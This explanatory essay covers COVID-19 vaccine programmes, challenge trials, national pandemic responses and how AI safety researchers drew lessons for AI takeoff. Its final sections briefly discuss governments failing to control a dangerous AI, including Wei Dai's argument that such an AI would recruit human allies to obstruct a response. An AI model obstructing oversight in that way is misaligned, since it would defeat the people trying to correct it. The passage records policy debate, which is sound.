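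Companies had commercial reasons for their choices about challenge trials. Pfizer and Moderna told Congress in July 2020 that they had no plans for them, because their phase 3 trials were about to start. Johnson & Johnson's phase 3 trial was due to start later, and the company feared that infections might have fallen by then, so it paid to have a challenge virus ready as a backup. Its phase 3 trial finished before the virus could be used.

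The advocates' best complaint is against the NIH. Matthew Memoli, an NIH researcher, suggested preparing for challenge trials in early March. The agency did not ask him to write a plan until July, and did not announce a contract to manufacture the virus until August. The virus wasn't ready until after the FDA had authorised the first vaccines. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's work on infectious diseases, called challenge trials a "Plan C or D", for use only if too little virus was circulating for phase 3 trials. That was a sensible rule for when to run them, but it didn't justify delaying the preparations. If infections had collapsed in September, or if the first vaccines had failed, challenge trials would still have been months away.

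It would also have been cheap. Britain's £33.6 million was about a quarter of 1% of the $18 billion that the United States spent on testing and manufacturing vaccines. *Use cases for human challenge trials*, written in the spring of 2020, found only limited uses for such trials at the time but still recommended starting work on the virus immediately.

### After the emergency

1Day Sooner helped persuade the US government to manufacture a challenge virus, but no American trial followed. The group has since campaigned for challenge trials of vaccines against hepatitis C and tuberculosis, and Open Philanthropy gave it another $2 million for its work on neglected diseases. *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* (Jackson, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) describes a later study in the British programme, which infected people who already had antibodies.

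Human challenge trials have spread, although it is unclear how much of this is due to 1Day Sooner. Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*, describe a coronavirus challenge study under way in Singapore and an international consortium using such studies to help develop vaccines against new coronaviruses. In Bangladesh, researchers enrolled 192 adults in a dengue vaccine trial and exposed them to a weakened virus 6, 12 or 24 months after vaccination. None developed a dengue-like illness, but the final results on whether the vaccine worked were not yet available.

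In an earlier dengue study, volunteers who had received an experimental vaccine became sicker after exposure than unvaccinated ones. Researchers want to discover this kind of danger before they give a vaccine to thousands of people. At the symposium in June 2025, experts from the Australian and European regulators said they were open to seeing challenge results in applications for dengue vaccines, but they still wanted large field trials to show that a vaccine is safe and works in many kinds of people.

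## How did governments get vaccines made in under a year?

Human challenge trials might have shortened one step in producing a COVID-19 vaccine. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, shortened most of the others by running them at the same time and paying for work that might prove useless. A new vaccine normally takes ten years or more, but the FDA authorised the first one for COVID-19 eleven months after China published the virus's genetic sequence.

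Robert Kadlec, who ran emergency preparedness at the health department, and Peter Marks, who led vaccine regulation at the FDA, proposed Operation Warp Speed in April 2020. The health secretary took their plan to the White House, and the programme began on 15 May, according to American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed*. It started with about $10 billion from Congress. Officials then moved in money from other health programmes, including $6 billion from the national stockpile of medical supplies, and the budget reached roughly $18 billion, according to D'Souza and Snyder's *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*. That budget was less than the estimated $26 billion the pandemic was costing the country each day.

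### Six vaccines at once

Officials backed six vaccines, two each of three types. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that the body's cells use to make a piece of the virus. A viral-vector vaccine uses a harmless virus to deliver similar instructions, and a protein vaccine contains the piece itself.

| Vaccine | Type | FDA authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | December 2020 |
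| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Never |
| Novavax | Protein | July 2022 |
| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | Never |

No company had ever brought an mRNA vaccine to market, and some scientists doubted that one would work. D'Souza and Snyder explain why it still made sense to include mRNA vaccines. Economists had estimated that the four most promising candidates in the world each had a 29% chance of success. If their outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 75% (1 − 0.71⁴). But three of the four used killed virus, and if that method didn't suit this disease, all three would fail. Allowing for this, the chance of at least one success was only 63%. Replacing one of the killed-virus vaccines with an mRNA vaccine raised it to 66%, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 22% chance of success.

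By a rough calculation, the government should have funded well over six vaccine candidates. The budget comes to about $3 billion per candidate. D'Souza and Snyder cite an estimate that getting the programme's supply of vaccine three months sooner was worth $390 billion to the United States. If success is worth only that much, a $3 billion candidate pays for itself by raising the chance of success by 0.8 percentage points. If each candidate independently has a 29% chance of success, the first adds 29 points, the second 21, the fourth 10 and the tenth 1.3, so even the tenth would have been worth funding.

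This estimate is too generous, because real candidates can fail for the same reason and those chosen later are weaker. In 2020 a group of economists called for spending $70 billion to back 15 to 20 vaccines. The last few would each have raised the chance of getting a vaccine by less than half a percentage point, so at $3.5 billion apiece they made sense only if having a vaccine was worth more than $700 billion. That is plausible, since failure could have meant years without one.

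Testing the candidates one at a time would have been cheaper, because the government could have stopped at the first success. But if each took a year to test, the fourth would not have been ready until 2024.

### Paying before the results

A drug company usually waits for approval before it builds much manufacturing capacity, because a factory for a failed vaccine may be worthless. Operation Warp Speed paid for factories, vials and syringes while the trials were still running. If building early saved three months, it was worth an estimated $390 billion.

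The financial terms varied by company, with taxpayers carrying most of the risk for Moderna's vaccine and Pfizer carrying its own. Moderna was too small to take the risk alone, so the government promised it up to $483 million for development and early trials and another $472 million, mainly for phase 3. Later the government committed up to $1.5 billion for manufacturing and delivering 100 million doses, according to Robertson and Wu's *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed* (2023). Pfizer took no money for development. D'Souza and Snyder presume that it wanted to keep the government from claiming any of its intellectual property. Pfizer agreed to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only if the FDA authorised the vaccine. The other companies had a guaranteed buyer even if the FDA turned their vaccines down, as the Institute for Progress's *How To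 Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) explains.

Economists call payment for attempts "push" funding and payment for success "pull" funding. Suppose five companies each need $1 billion to develop a vaccine, and their chances of success are 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The weakest will take part only for a reward of at least $10 billion, since it has a one in ten chance of collecting. If every successful company gets the same reward, the government should expect to pay an average of 1.5 rewards, or $15 billion. With push funding, it could cover all five companies' costs for $5 billion.

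With push funding, companies may exaggerate their costs or take money for projects they don't believe in, and they have less reason to turn a promising result into millions of doses. D'Souza and Snyder describe a mixture in which the government pays 85% of the costs in advance and covers the rest with rewards. In the example, this would cost $6.5 billion, and a company that failed would still lose money.

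### Soldiers and short chains of command

Warp Speed had two leaders. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, supplied the scientific judgment, and General Gustave Perna, who had managed the US Army's supply chains, ran the operation. They answered to a board that could make decisions without White House approval, though its members met regularly with Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and adviser.

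Each vaccine had a team drawn from industry and several agencies. Every agency except the FDA had to inform the team's leader before contacting the manufacturer, so companies did not get conflicting instructions. Officials posted inside the factories reported problems as they arose.

The military did much of the practical work. Army engineers oversaw factory expansions, and cargo planes carried machinery. The Defense Department used a wartime law to put 18 supply contracts ahead of suppliers' other orders. It also worked with customs officials to speed up imports, and the programme got quick visas for foreign technicians. Planners repeatedly tested the shipping of vials before any vaccine was available.

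The programme met its deadline for producing a vaccine but missed its target for doses. Robertson and Wu report that it aimed for 300 million by January 2021 and released just over 63 million within a year. D'Souza and Snyder cite an estimate that the vaccines saved 140,000 American lives in about six months, compared with having no vaccines at all. Some of the vaccines, Pfizer's especially, might have arrived without Warp Speed, though later or in smaller quantities, so the programme deserves credit for part of that total.

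### The UK Vaccine Taskforce

Britain reached a similar design after a weaker start. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wanted a dedicated team outside the health department, and the business department set up a vaccine taskforce in the spring of 2020. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in new drugs, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the taskforce's first officials knew little about the drug industry and had no close relationships with vaccine companies. She became chair in May, reported to the prime minister, and relaunched the taskforce with industry experts she had chosen and specialist civil servants. Like Warp Speed, the taskforce paid for several kinds of vaccine before anyone knew which would work. The government later modelled its first body on advanced AI on the taskforce.

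The inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on vaccines in the *Module 4 Report* on 16 April 2026. She called vaccines one of the success stories of the pandemic. Britain started vaccinating before any other European country and gave about 132 million doses in 2021. The *Module 4 Chair's Statement* cites a study estimating that vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and over 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. Like the American figure, this estimate measures the benefit of having vaccines at all. Hallett credited the taskforce and the decision to fund vaccines at risk, but also decades of research, Britain's strength in clinical trials and a flexible regulator.

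She also had serious criticisms:

- **Manufacturing.** Britain entered the pandemic with too few places to make vaccines. The government had granted £65 million for a new manufacturing centre in 2018, but it was not operating when the virus arrived. One witness blamed "a very considerable amount of dithering", according to The Independent's *Covid inquiry* (2026).
- **Unequal uptake.** Fewer people accepted vaccination in poor areas and some ethnic minority communities. Officials could have predicted this and planned for it better.
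- **Compensation.** People harmed by a vaccine could get £120,000, but only if it left them at least 60% disabled. Between 2021 and 2023 the scheme paid 125 applicants and refused 2,266.

The search for treatments had more mixed results. A British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap anti-inflammatory drug, helped patients seriously ill with COVID-19. By March 2021 it had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide. But in a closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a lawyer contrasted the vaccine programme, which had "the highest possible priority, independence and funding", with a slower, more bureaucratic one for treatments. This left behind people with weak immune systems, who were at high risk and got little protection from vaccines.

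### Proof of competence, or a special case?

American Affairs, a policy journal, presents Warp Speed as proof of what the US government can still do, despite "forty years of ideological assault" on the idea that it should steer industry. On this reading, the programme refutes any general claim that governments are incompetent, because officials understood the problem, chose well among uncertain technologies and carried out a complicated plan within months.

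Alex Tabarrok, who had criticised the FDA for years, supported Warp Speed from the beginning and thought it should have backed more vaccines. But in Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn't and Can't Do*, he warned against expecting the same results elsewhere. He pointed out that the programme made no scientific discoveries and that some of its bets failed. The government mostly enlarged things that people already knew how to do, such as running trials and making vials. Tabarrok listed four conditions for repeating the success:

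- The science already exists, and the task is to use it on a large scale.
- The government is willing to lift regulations.
- The benefit to society is far larger than any company's profit. Tabarrok put the ratio for COVID-19 vaccines at a hundred to one or more, which meant that even wasteful spending was worthwhile.
- The people doing the work are already highly motivated.

His best candidate for another Warp Speed was protecting the electrical grid from solar storms, and he admitted that it lacked the fourth condition.

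D'Souza and Snyder reach a similar view. They recommend the full model for emergencies that are very large, need a fast response, and harm many people besides those who would pay for a solution. They doubt that Alzheimer's disease qualifies, because it isn't a sudden emergency and ordinary markets already reward a successful drug. Robertson and Wu would also rule out goals that are too broad, such as curing cancer, or too politically divisive. Their advice came out of a 2022 conference that 1Day Sooner, the group for challenge-trial volunteers, helped to organise. So at least some of those who had complained most about slow vaccines were also trying to learn from the government's success.

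Pessimists can fairly say that Warp Speed worked by avoiding normal procedure. By March 2021 the government had committed $12.5 billion through flexible contracts. The guidebook for these contracts runs to 53 pages, compared with 1,988 for the usual federal purchasing rules, according to *Rules for Operating at Warp Speed* in Issues in Science and Technology. The committee that Congress created to coordinate medical responses to biological threats had no formal part in the programme. One senior defence official thought this helped, because decisions came quickly when health experts were not in charge.

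The normal rules still serve a purpose, because they make it easier to find out who got public money and why. The flexible contracts left less of a record. Some of the speed also came from the FDA putting COVID-19 vaccines ahead of everything else. That allowed it to turn a letter into official guidance in two weeks, a job that usually takes a year. The agency could not give every drug that treatment without far more staff, which weakens any argument that it could always work as fast as it did in 2020.

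Warp Speed did rely on earlier science and private firms, but government deserves some of the credit for that science. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began funding work on mRNA vaccines in 2010, after its programme manager Dan Wattendorf argued that they would be much faster to make. It gave Moderna $25 million in 2013. Large drug companies weren't interested, because the new method would have cost billions and disrupted their existing business. By 2019 Moderna had good results from an early trial against another virus, but nobody had paid to produce such vaccines on a large scale. Wattendorf thought it had taken COVID-19 to change that, and that emergency funding couldn't replace planning.

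The same government did less well with tests. A parallel programme spent $1.5 billion on developing new tests and helped make more than 840 million available between late 2020 and 2021, but home tests arrived later and were scarcer than in some other countries. D'Souza and Snyder blame attitudes at the FDA and the CDC more than any technical problem. They also note that the testing programme used only push funding and did less to simplify regulation. Tests and vaccines differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the cause, but the administration's general level of competence does not easily explain such different results from two programmes it ran at the same time.

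The programmes therefore refute the broad claim that governments cannot handle an unfamiliar danger. They are much weaker evidence that governments will prepare for one. Once thousands of people were dying and the economy had shut down, leaders had strong reason to spend billions. Britain awarded £65 million for a vaccine manufacturing centre in 2018, when there was no such pressure, and the centre was still not running when the pandemic began.

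### What became of the programmes

Hallett said of the capability Britain had in 2020, "We must not allow it to wither," but much of it already had. The government disbanded the taskforce and in 2022 sold the manufacturing centre, by then a £200 million project, to a drug company. LSE's *Mission Possible* (2023) calls this a "dismantling" of what had made the programme succeed. Hallett recommended a permanent panel of drug-industry experts to oversee preparations, a good deal less than the National Vaccines Agency that was proposed in evidence to her inquiry. Britain did gain new capability through a ten-year partnership that Moderna signed with the government in 2022. Moderna opened a factory, and in September 2025 regulators authorised it to supply British-made vaccines.

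The US government later turned against mRNA technology. President Trump had once called mRNA vaccines a "modern-day miracle", but in his second term he chose Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary. In May 2025 the health department cancelled a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. In August it began winding down 22 more mRNA projects, worth almost $500 million, at the agency that had funded much of Warp Speed. ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025) reports that some contracts in their final stages could continue, but the department would start no new mRNA projects.

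Kennedy said the vaccines did not protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Their protection against infection does fade, but Hallett found they had significantly protected people against serious illness and death, which was the main reason for buying them.

The damage went beyond mRNA. *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026) reported that states and local communities lost an estimated $11.4 billion in pandemic response funds between the start of 2025 and December 2026. *How Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s Vaccine Agenda Risks a Resurgence* (Callahan, 2026) reported that Kennedy was considering changes that could drive manufacturers out of the American market.

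The cuts did not affect mRNA projects elsewhere in the health department, and in 2026 the FDA approved the first mRNA flu vaccine. In August 2026 the agency that had ended the 22 projects raised a prize fund for new antiviral drugs to $150 million. Officials could still run an ambitious programme when their leaders wanted one. But Warp Speed had succeeded by choosing among vaccines already in development, and the government had now cancelled some of the most likely candidates for a bird flu pandemic.

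## Why did some countries handle COVID-19 much better than others?

People who drew pessimistic lessons from the pandemic often wrote as if every government had failed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a cautious version of this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's pessimistic forecasts about AI. In 2019 he had thought there was about an even chance that humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very high stakes, but COVID-19 made him less confident.

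In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a commenter with first-hand experience of how governments work objected that early responses had ranged from very poor in the United States to quite good in Taiwan. The commenter said that Australia, the Czech Republic, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland had also done mostly sensible things early, and guessed that a good early response was one or two standard deviations better than a typical one. On a bell curve, about one government in six would be at least one standard deviation above average and one in 44 at least two, so good responses were uncommon but within the ability of ordinary governments.

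### Excess mortality

Reported COVID-19 deaths are a poor way to compare countries, because a country that tests few people finds few cases. Countries also defined COVID-19 deaths differently. Until August 2020, England's daily count included anyone who had ever tested positive and later died, whatever the cause.

Researchers therefore prefer excess mortality, which is deaths from all causes minus the number expected from earlier years. If they expect 100,000 deaths in a country in a year and it records 112,000, its excess mortality is 12,000 deaths, or 12%, even if doctors diagnosed COVID-19 in only 4,000 of the dead. During the first wave, one forum commenter who knew that Japan was testing too little multiplied its confirmed deaths by about four to be safe. But Japan recorded roughly 8,000 fewer deaths in 2020 than in 2019, so its doctors probably did not miss a large epidemic.

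The measure is imperfect because it includes people who died because hospitals were full or lockdown kept them away from a doctor, and it subtracts people who would have died of flu in a normal winter but didn't. It also requires good records. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) covers only 59 countries because it required continuous monthly figures from before and during the pandemic.

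The table uses a crude version of excess mortality, comparing each year's deaths with those in 2019. The figures come from official national death counts, and the last column totals the extra deaths over all three years.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Extra deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | −5% | +2% | +13% | 70 |
| Taiwan | −2% | +4% | +18% | 150 |
| South Korea | +3% | +8% | +26% | 210 |
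| United Kingdom | +14% | +10% | +9% | 300 |
| United States | +19% | +21% | +15% | 470 |
| Czech Republic | +15% | +25% | +7% | 490 |

This method overstates the total for countries that are ageing quickly. South Korea's deaths had been rising by about 2% a year before the pandemic, and allowing for that trend would lower its total from about 210 to about 140. Even without that correction, more than 800,000 fewer Americans would have died if the United States had done as well as South Korea. Authorising vaccines a few weeks earlier might have saved thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of lives, so the critics who concentrated on the FDA were looking at a fairly small part of what went wrong.

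Restrictions also did harm, and people in the LessWrong discussion disagreed sharply about whether Australia's were worth it. By mid-2022 Australia had about 364 confirmed COVID-19 deaths per million people, compared with about 3,015 in the United States. One participant thought its lockdowns had still done more harm than an uncontrolled epidemic would have, and others pointed out that it had stopped its own citizens from leaving. A resident of Queensland remembered one long lockdown, a few that lasted only days, and otherwise nearly two years of mostly normal life.

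Taiwan is a better case for the optimists, because it avoided most of this trade-off in 2020. An Econlib article compared it with Sweden because both had refused to close schools and restaurants. Taiwan had far fewer deaths, and its economy had shrunk by only 0.1% over the previous year. But according to the article, cultural and political differences may have left Sweden with no real chance of copying Taiwan in early 2020.

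### The countries that looked best prepared

In October 2019 three organisations published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic. Open Philanthropy helped fund it. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain second with 77.9. South Korea was ninth, New Zealand 35th and the Czech Republic 42nd. Taiwan was not on the list.

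The average score was only 40, and the index's creators warned that no country was fully prepared. But the ranking was badly wrong for most of these countries. The index mainly measured things that outsiders can check, such as laws, plans and laboratories. These help only if someone decides to use them in time, and the index could not predict whether a president or prime minister would.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) was the most thorough early test of such indices, covering 177 countries up to September 2021. It measured how many people caught the virus separately from how many of those infected died, since a death count combines the two. It adjusted for conditions that governments could not quickly change, such as the age of the population. Preparedness scores had no meaningful relationship with either outcome. Age alone explained almost half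 of the variation in how deadly infections were, because COVID-19 mostly killed old people.

Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government, and especially where they trusted each other. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, the world would have had 13% fewer infections. For trust in other people, the figure was 40%. Both estimates assume that trust caused the difference.

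Later research has been more favorable to the index. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries kept fuller records of infections and deaths. Comparisons based on reported deaths therefore make these countries look worse, because they record more of their deaths. In 2023 Ledesma and other colleagues had also reported that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality, after adjusting for age and under-reporting. One author of the 2024 study worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index, but the point about records is sound regardless. The index may therefore help explain the difference between Denmark and a very poor country, but it was still useless for predicting that New Zealand would do better than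 the United States.

### Experience, geography and state capacity

In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter who had defended governments thought the difference came from an adviser who understood the problem well and reached leaders when they panicked, previous experience with SARS, trust in institutions, technology, and the government's ability to do many things quickly.

Taiwan and South Korea illustrate the case for experience. SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and Taiwanese officials began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. South Korea had too few tests during its 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and afterwards changed its rules so that companies could get tests approved quickly in an emergency. In late January 2020, South Korean officials asked companies to make COVID-19 tests. They approved the first about a week later, around the time the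 FDA authorised the CDC's faulty kit.

But Canada had the deadliest SARS outbreak outside Asia and did not respond to COVID-19 as Taiwan did, while New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS and did better than either. A bad outbreak helps a country handle the next one if officials change something afterwards. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the good responses to COVID-19 offer little hope for AI if they depended on past pandemics, which have no equivalent in AI.

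Geography helped too, though people often give it too much credit. New Zealand and Taiwan are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed, but Britain is also an island and did not use that advantage. Rosental (2020) warned against comparing places without considering how crowded they are. New Jersey has almost 400 people per square kilometre and Wyoming about two, so nobody would expect the virus to spread equally fast in both. Rosental thought Sweden's low density, a fifteenth of Belgium's, had made its light restrictions look wiser than they were. That is a fair warning about Sweden, but low density cannot explain the success of Taiwan and South Korea, which are both more crowded than Belgium.

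Some statistical evidence supports state capacity as an explanation. Liang and colleagues (2020) studied 169 countries and found fewer reported deaths where the World Bank rated the government as more effective and where there was more testing. They used reported deaths from the first months of the pandemic, so they could not tell how those governments would do later.

All these studies have too few countries to separate so many possible causes. Taiwan, South Korea and Vietnam have high state capacity, recent experience of epidemics or a habit of wearing masks, and they may also have learned from each other, so they aren't three independent tests. Wealth also complicates comparisons, because rich countries score well on preparedness but have older populations. *Structural gradients in excess mortality* analyses advanced and emerging economies separately for this reason. Luck is harder to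 control for. Northern Italy had a large outbreak before anyone in Europe knew what to look for, while governments elsewhere had two or three weeks to watch it.

### Britain's late decisions

Britain had that warning and a rich, well-advised government, but it still acted late. In November 2025, Heather Hallett's UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on political decisions by the UK government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the response of all four as "too little, too late".

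The government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, first met on 22 January 2020. Hallett called February a "lost month", according to RNZ (2025). Britain was testing so few people that ministers did not know how far the virus had spread. The health department gave ministers misleading assurances, and many people believed the country was well prepared, as its second place in the index suggested. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. The government advised people to limit contact with others on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

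Hallett rejected the criticism that the lockdown was wrong. In a statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, she said that governments had no choice by then, but that "it was through their own acts and omissions that they had no choice." Earlier and milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

The most widely reported finding was that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Such estimates depend on how fast infections were doubling. If infections double every seven days, taking the same measures a week earlier halves the size of the wave, and if they double every three and a half days, it cuts the wave by three quarters. Early estimates of the doubling time in Britain were closer to the shorter figure, so 48% is not unreasonably high. The weak point is the assumption that people would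 have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when fewer of them were frightened.

In a letter of February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the inquiry's executive summary said modelling had "established" the number, although every model is uncertain. The summary had also misdescribed the scenario. Neil Ferguson, whose evidence the inquiry had used, confirmed that the model started both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Moving only the lockdown would probably have had a smaller effect. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted on the inquiry's behalf that "established" was too definite, but noted that the full report had used more careful language and that Hallett had based her conclusion about timing on all the evidence.

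Lockdown sceptics rejected the estimate. An article in UnHerd (2025) called it "simply not credible", citing a review of many studies which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. It also cited a comparison in which countries that locked down earlier did not have lower excess deaths. These findings are a good reason to doubt that legal orders alone reduced deaths, since many people stay at home anyway once a virus is killing people around them. They are weaker evidence about one week in March, when infections were growing very fast. The effect of timing is also hard to judge by comparing countries, because a government facing a worse outbreak has more reason to lock down early.

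The mistakes of the following autumn are harder to excuse. Ministers now had more tests, and in May they had simplified the confusing system of committees that received scientific advice. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that officials became better at asking questions (Hallett 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). Yet the UK government chose weak restrictions for England despite warnings, and had to order a second lockdown on 5 November. The inquiry thought that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have made this unnecessary. Wales waited 18 days after scientists advised further restrictions. Northern Ireland's divided ministers agreed to four weeks of restrictions when their advisers wanted six. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a national lockdown that autumn.

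Ignorance explains much of the failure in March but little of the failure in the autumn, when leaders had to take unpopular measures before hospitals filled up. The inquiry found a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the centre of the UK government.

### Good governments that got worse

The same British government authorised the first vaccine a month after that second lockdown began. When the Delta variant arrived in the spring of 2021, all four governments delayed lifting restrictions so that more people could get vaccinated first, and the inquiry credited them with learning from earlier lockdowns.

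The Czech Republic, by contrast, started well and then did badly. In March 2020 it closed its borders and made masks compulsory before most of Europe, and it came through the first wave with a few hundred deaths. That summer, people in Prague held a long public dinner on the Charles Bridge to say farewell to the virus. In August the health ministry announced that compulsory masks would return, but Prime Minister Andrej Babiš, with regional elections due in October, had most of the plan withdrawn. By October the country had one of the fastest-growing epidemics in the world, and Babiš admitted that he had got carried away by the summer mood. The commenter who listed it among the sensible countries was talking only about the early response, and was right about that.

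Taiwan and South Korea were slow to get vaccines in 2021, partly because they had so few infections that the need seemed less urgent. Most of their extra deaths came in 2022, when they stopped trying to suppress the virus. By then most people had been able to get vaccinated, so delaying infections had still saved a great many lives. In Hong Kong, by contrast, which had kept the virus out for two years, most residents over 80 were unvaccinated when the Omicron variant arrived in early 2022, and for a few weeks the city's death rate was among the highest any place had seen.

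A government's record in March 2020 was a poor guide to its record a year later, because closing a border, persuading old people to accept a vaccine and ordering doses are different jobs. Success at one can also reduce the pressure to do the next.

### Would one capable government be enough for AI?

New Zealand could protect its people from the virus even while the United States failed to, but it could do much less about a dangerous AI system built abroad. Suppose five countries could each build such a system, and each government independently has a 70% chance of controlling it. At least one would almost certainly succeed, but the chance that all five would is only 17%, compared with 70% if only one country could build the system.

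The number of countries that could build dangerous AI therefore matters as much as the quality of a typical government. Christiano thought that a policy of not building powerful AI would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. The commenter who had pointed to Taiwan was more hopeful, partly because most governments copy each other in a new crisis. The commenter thought that an adviser whom the American president trusted could probably get a moderately sensible policy adopted, and that other countries might then follow it. But governments that copy each other might equally adopt a bad policy.

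## How did COVID-19 become an argument about AI?

During the first wave of the pandemic, AI safety researchers began comparing it with AI risk. Many had hoped for a slow takeoff, a path to AGI that takes years and passes through visible stages, because governments would then have time to notice problems and react. COVID-19 gave them an example of how governments respond when they have that time.

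### Three advantages of a slow takeoff

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, made an influential early comparison in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She used Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by past standards.

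Krakovna listed three advantages that a slow takeoff should give, and argued that the world had enjoyed all of them with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them:

- **Learning from experience.** Weaker AI systems should cause smaller problems first, as SARS did before COVID-19. But the lessons of SARS did not carry over well to a virus that people can spread before they feel ill.
- **Warning signs.** Experts had predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years, and Western countries had at least a month to watch the epidemic in China. Most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or prepare to test people.
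- **Consensus.** As late as March 2020, people were still comparing the virus to flu. A government that wanted to act in time had to act before most people agreed, and risk looking as if it had panicked.

Krakovna expected consensus to be even harder to reach on AI than on COVID-19, because people might dismiss each advance as not real AI. She thought a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved first.

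The point about experience fits Europe and the United States better than Taiwan and South Korea, which had changed their procedures after earlier outbreaks. In a later update, Krakovna added more failures, such as Britain's delay in locking down against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, and hoped they might also learn from small AI disasters.

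Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had written about AI risk for many years, was more pessimistic. He replied that AI risk would become a partisan issue, and that a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to obstruct any effective response. He argued that better institutions would therefore require deep political reform, which somebody would already have achieved if it were easy.

COVID-19 did not change Wei Dai's or Krakovna's mind very much, and mostly illustrated what they already believed. Wei Dai had been pessimistic before the pandemic and said it had only filled in the details of how institutions were likely to fail. Krakovna called it a "minor update".

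More dramatically, the essayist Gwern Branwen called the coronavirus "x-risk on easy mode". (An x-risk, or existential risk, threatens humanity's survival or long-term future.) Respected people had warned of a pandemic for decades. It was easy to understand, had famous precedents and would have cost little to prepare for. It spread over months, and anyone could follow the case counts. Gwern thought that AI would be hard for every reason that the virus was easy, and that institutions would be too slow for any takeoff that lasted less than several decades. But Gwern also mentioned that cheap measures had stopped the virus in some places. Because some governments succeeded, the pandemic can't show that all governments would fail at a harder problem.

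### Soares's argument

By 2022 the argument had narrowed to gain-of-function research, experiments that can make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Scientists do this research to predict how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines. Some people suspected that such work in Wuhan had started the pandemic, while others thought the virus had come from animals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged those hoping for government action on AI to get gain-of-function research banned first. He argued that success would give them useful experience, while failure would rid them of their dangerous optimism sooner. One reader thought a ban was practically certain because intellectuals were easy to persuade, but allowed fifty years for it, roughly the time between the discovery that cigarettes cause cancer and bans on smoking.

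Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, turned the challenge into a full argument. Writing under his username, So8res (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, recalled telling effective altruists in early 2021 to do all they could to improve policy on pandemics, as practice for AI. His argument has roughly these steps:

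1. COVID-19 was a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that could alert governments to a larger danger of the same kind.
2. Banning gain-of-function research would have been an easy response, because few people wanted to do it, nobody made much money from it and governments often paid for it.
3. Governments did not ban it or do anything comparable, although people tried hard to persuade them.
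4. AI is a much harder problem, because enormous economic forces favour rushing ahead and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
5. A government that fails at an easier problem will also fail at a harder one.
6. So governments probably won't handle AI well, even after a warning shot.

The argument depends most on the claim that failing at an easier problem predicts failing at a harder one. Soares applied this claim to gain-of-function research and AI but did not defend it as a general rule.

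He considered two ways his opponents might still be right. AI might go well with only small and simple help from governments. Or governments might listen to senior advisers, and the effective altruists who were too junior to be heard in 2021 would be senior by 2041. He had some sympathy for the second idea but doubted that sensible advisers make much difference.

### Was there a warning, and was the task easy?

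In a comment on the post, Fabian Schimpf pointed out that most officials believed the virus had come from animals. If so, they had no reason to treat the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger replied that governments were also neglecting vaccine technology, which protects against natural viruses too. He added that the step from an accident with a weak AI system to the danger of a superintelligent one is much larger than the small step from a virus that may have leaked from a laboratory to one that did.

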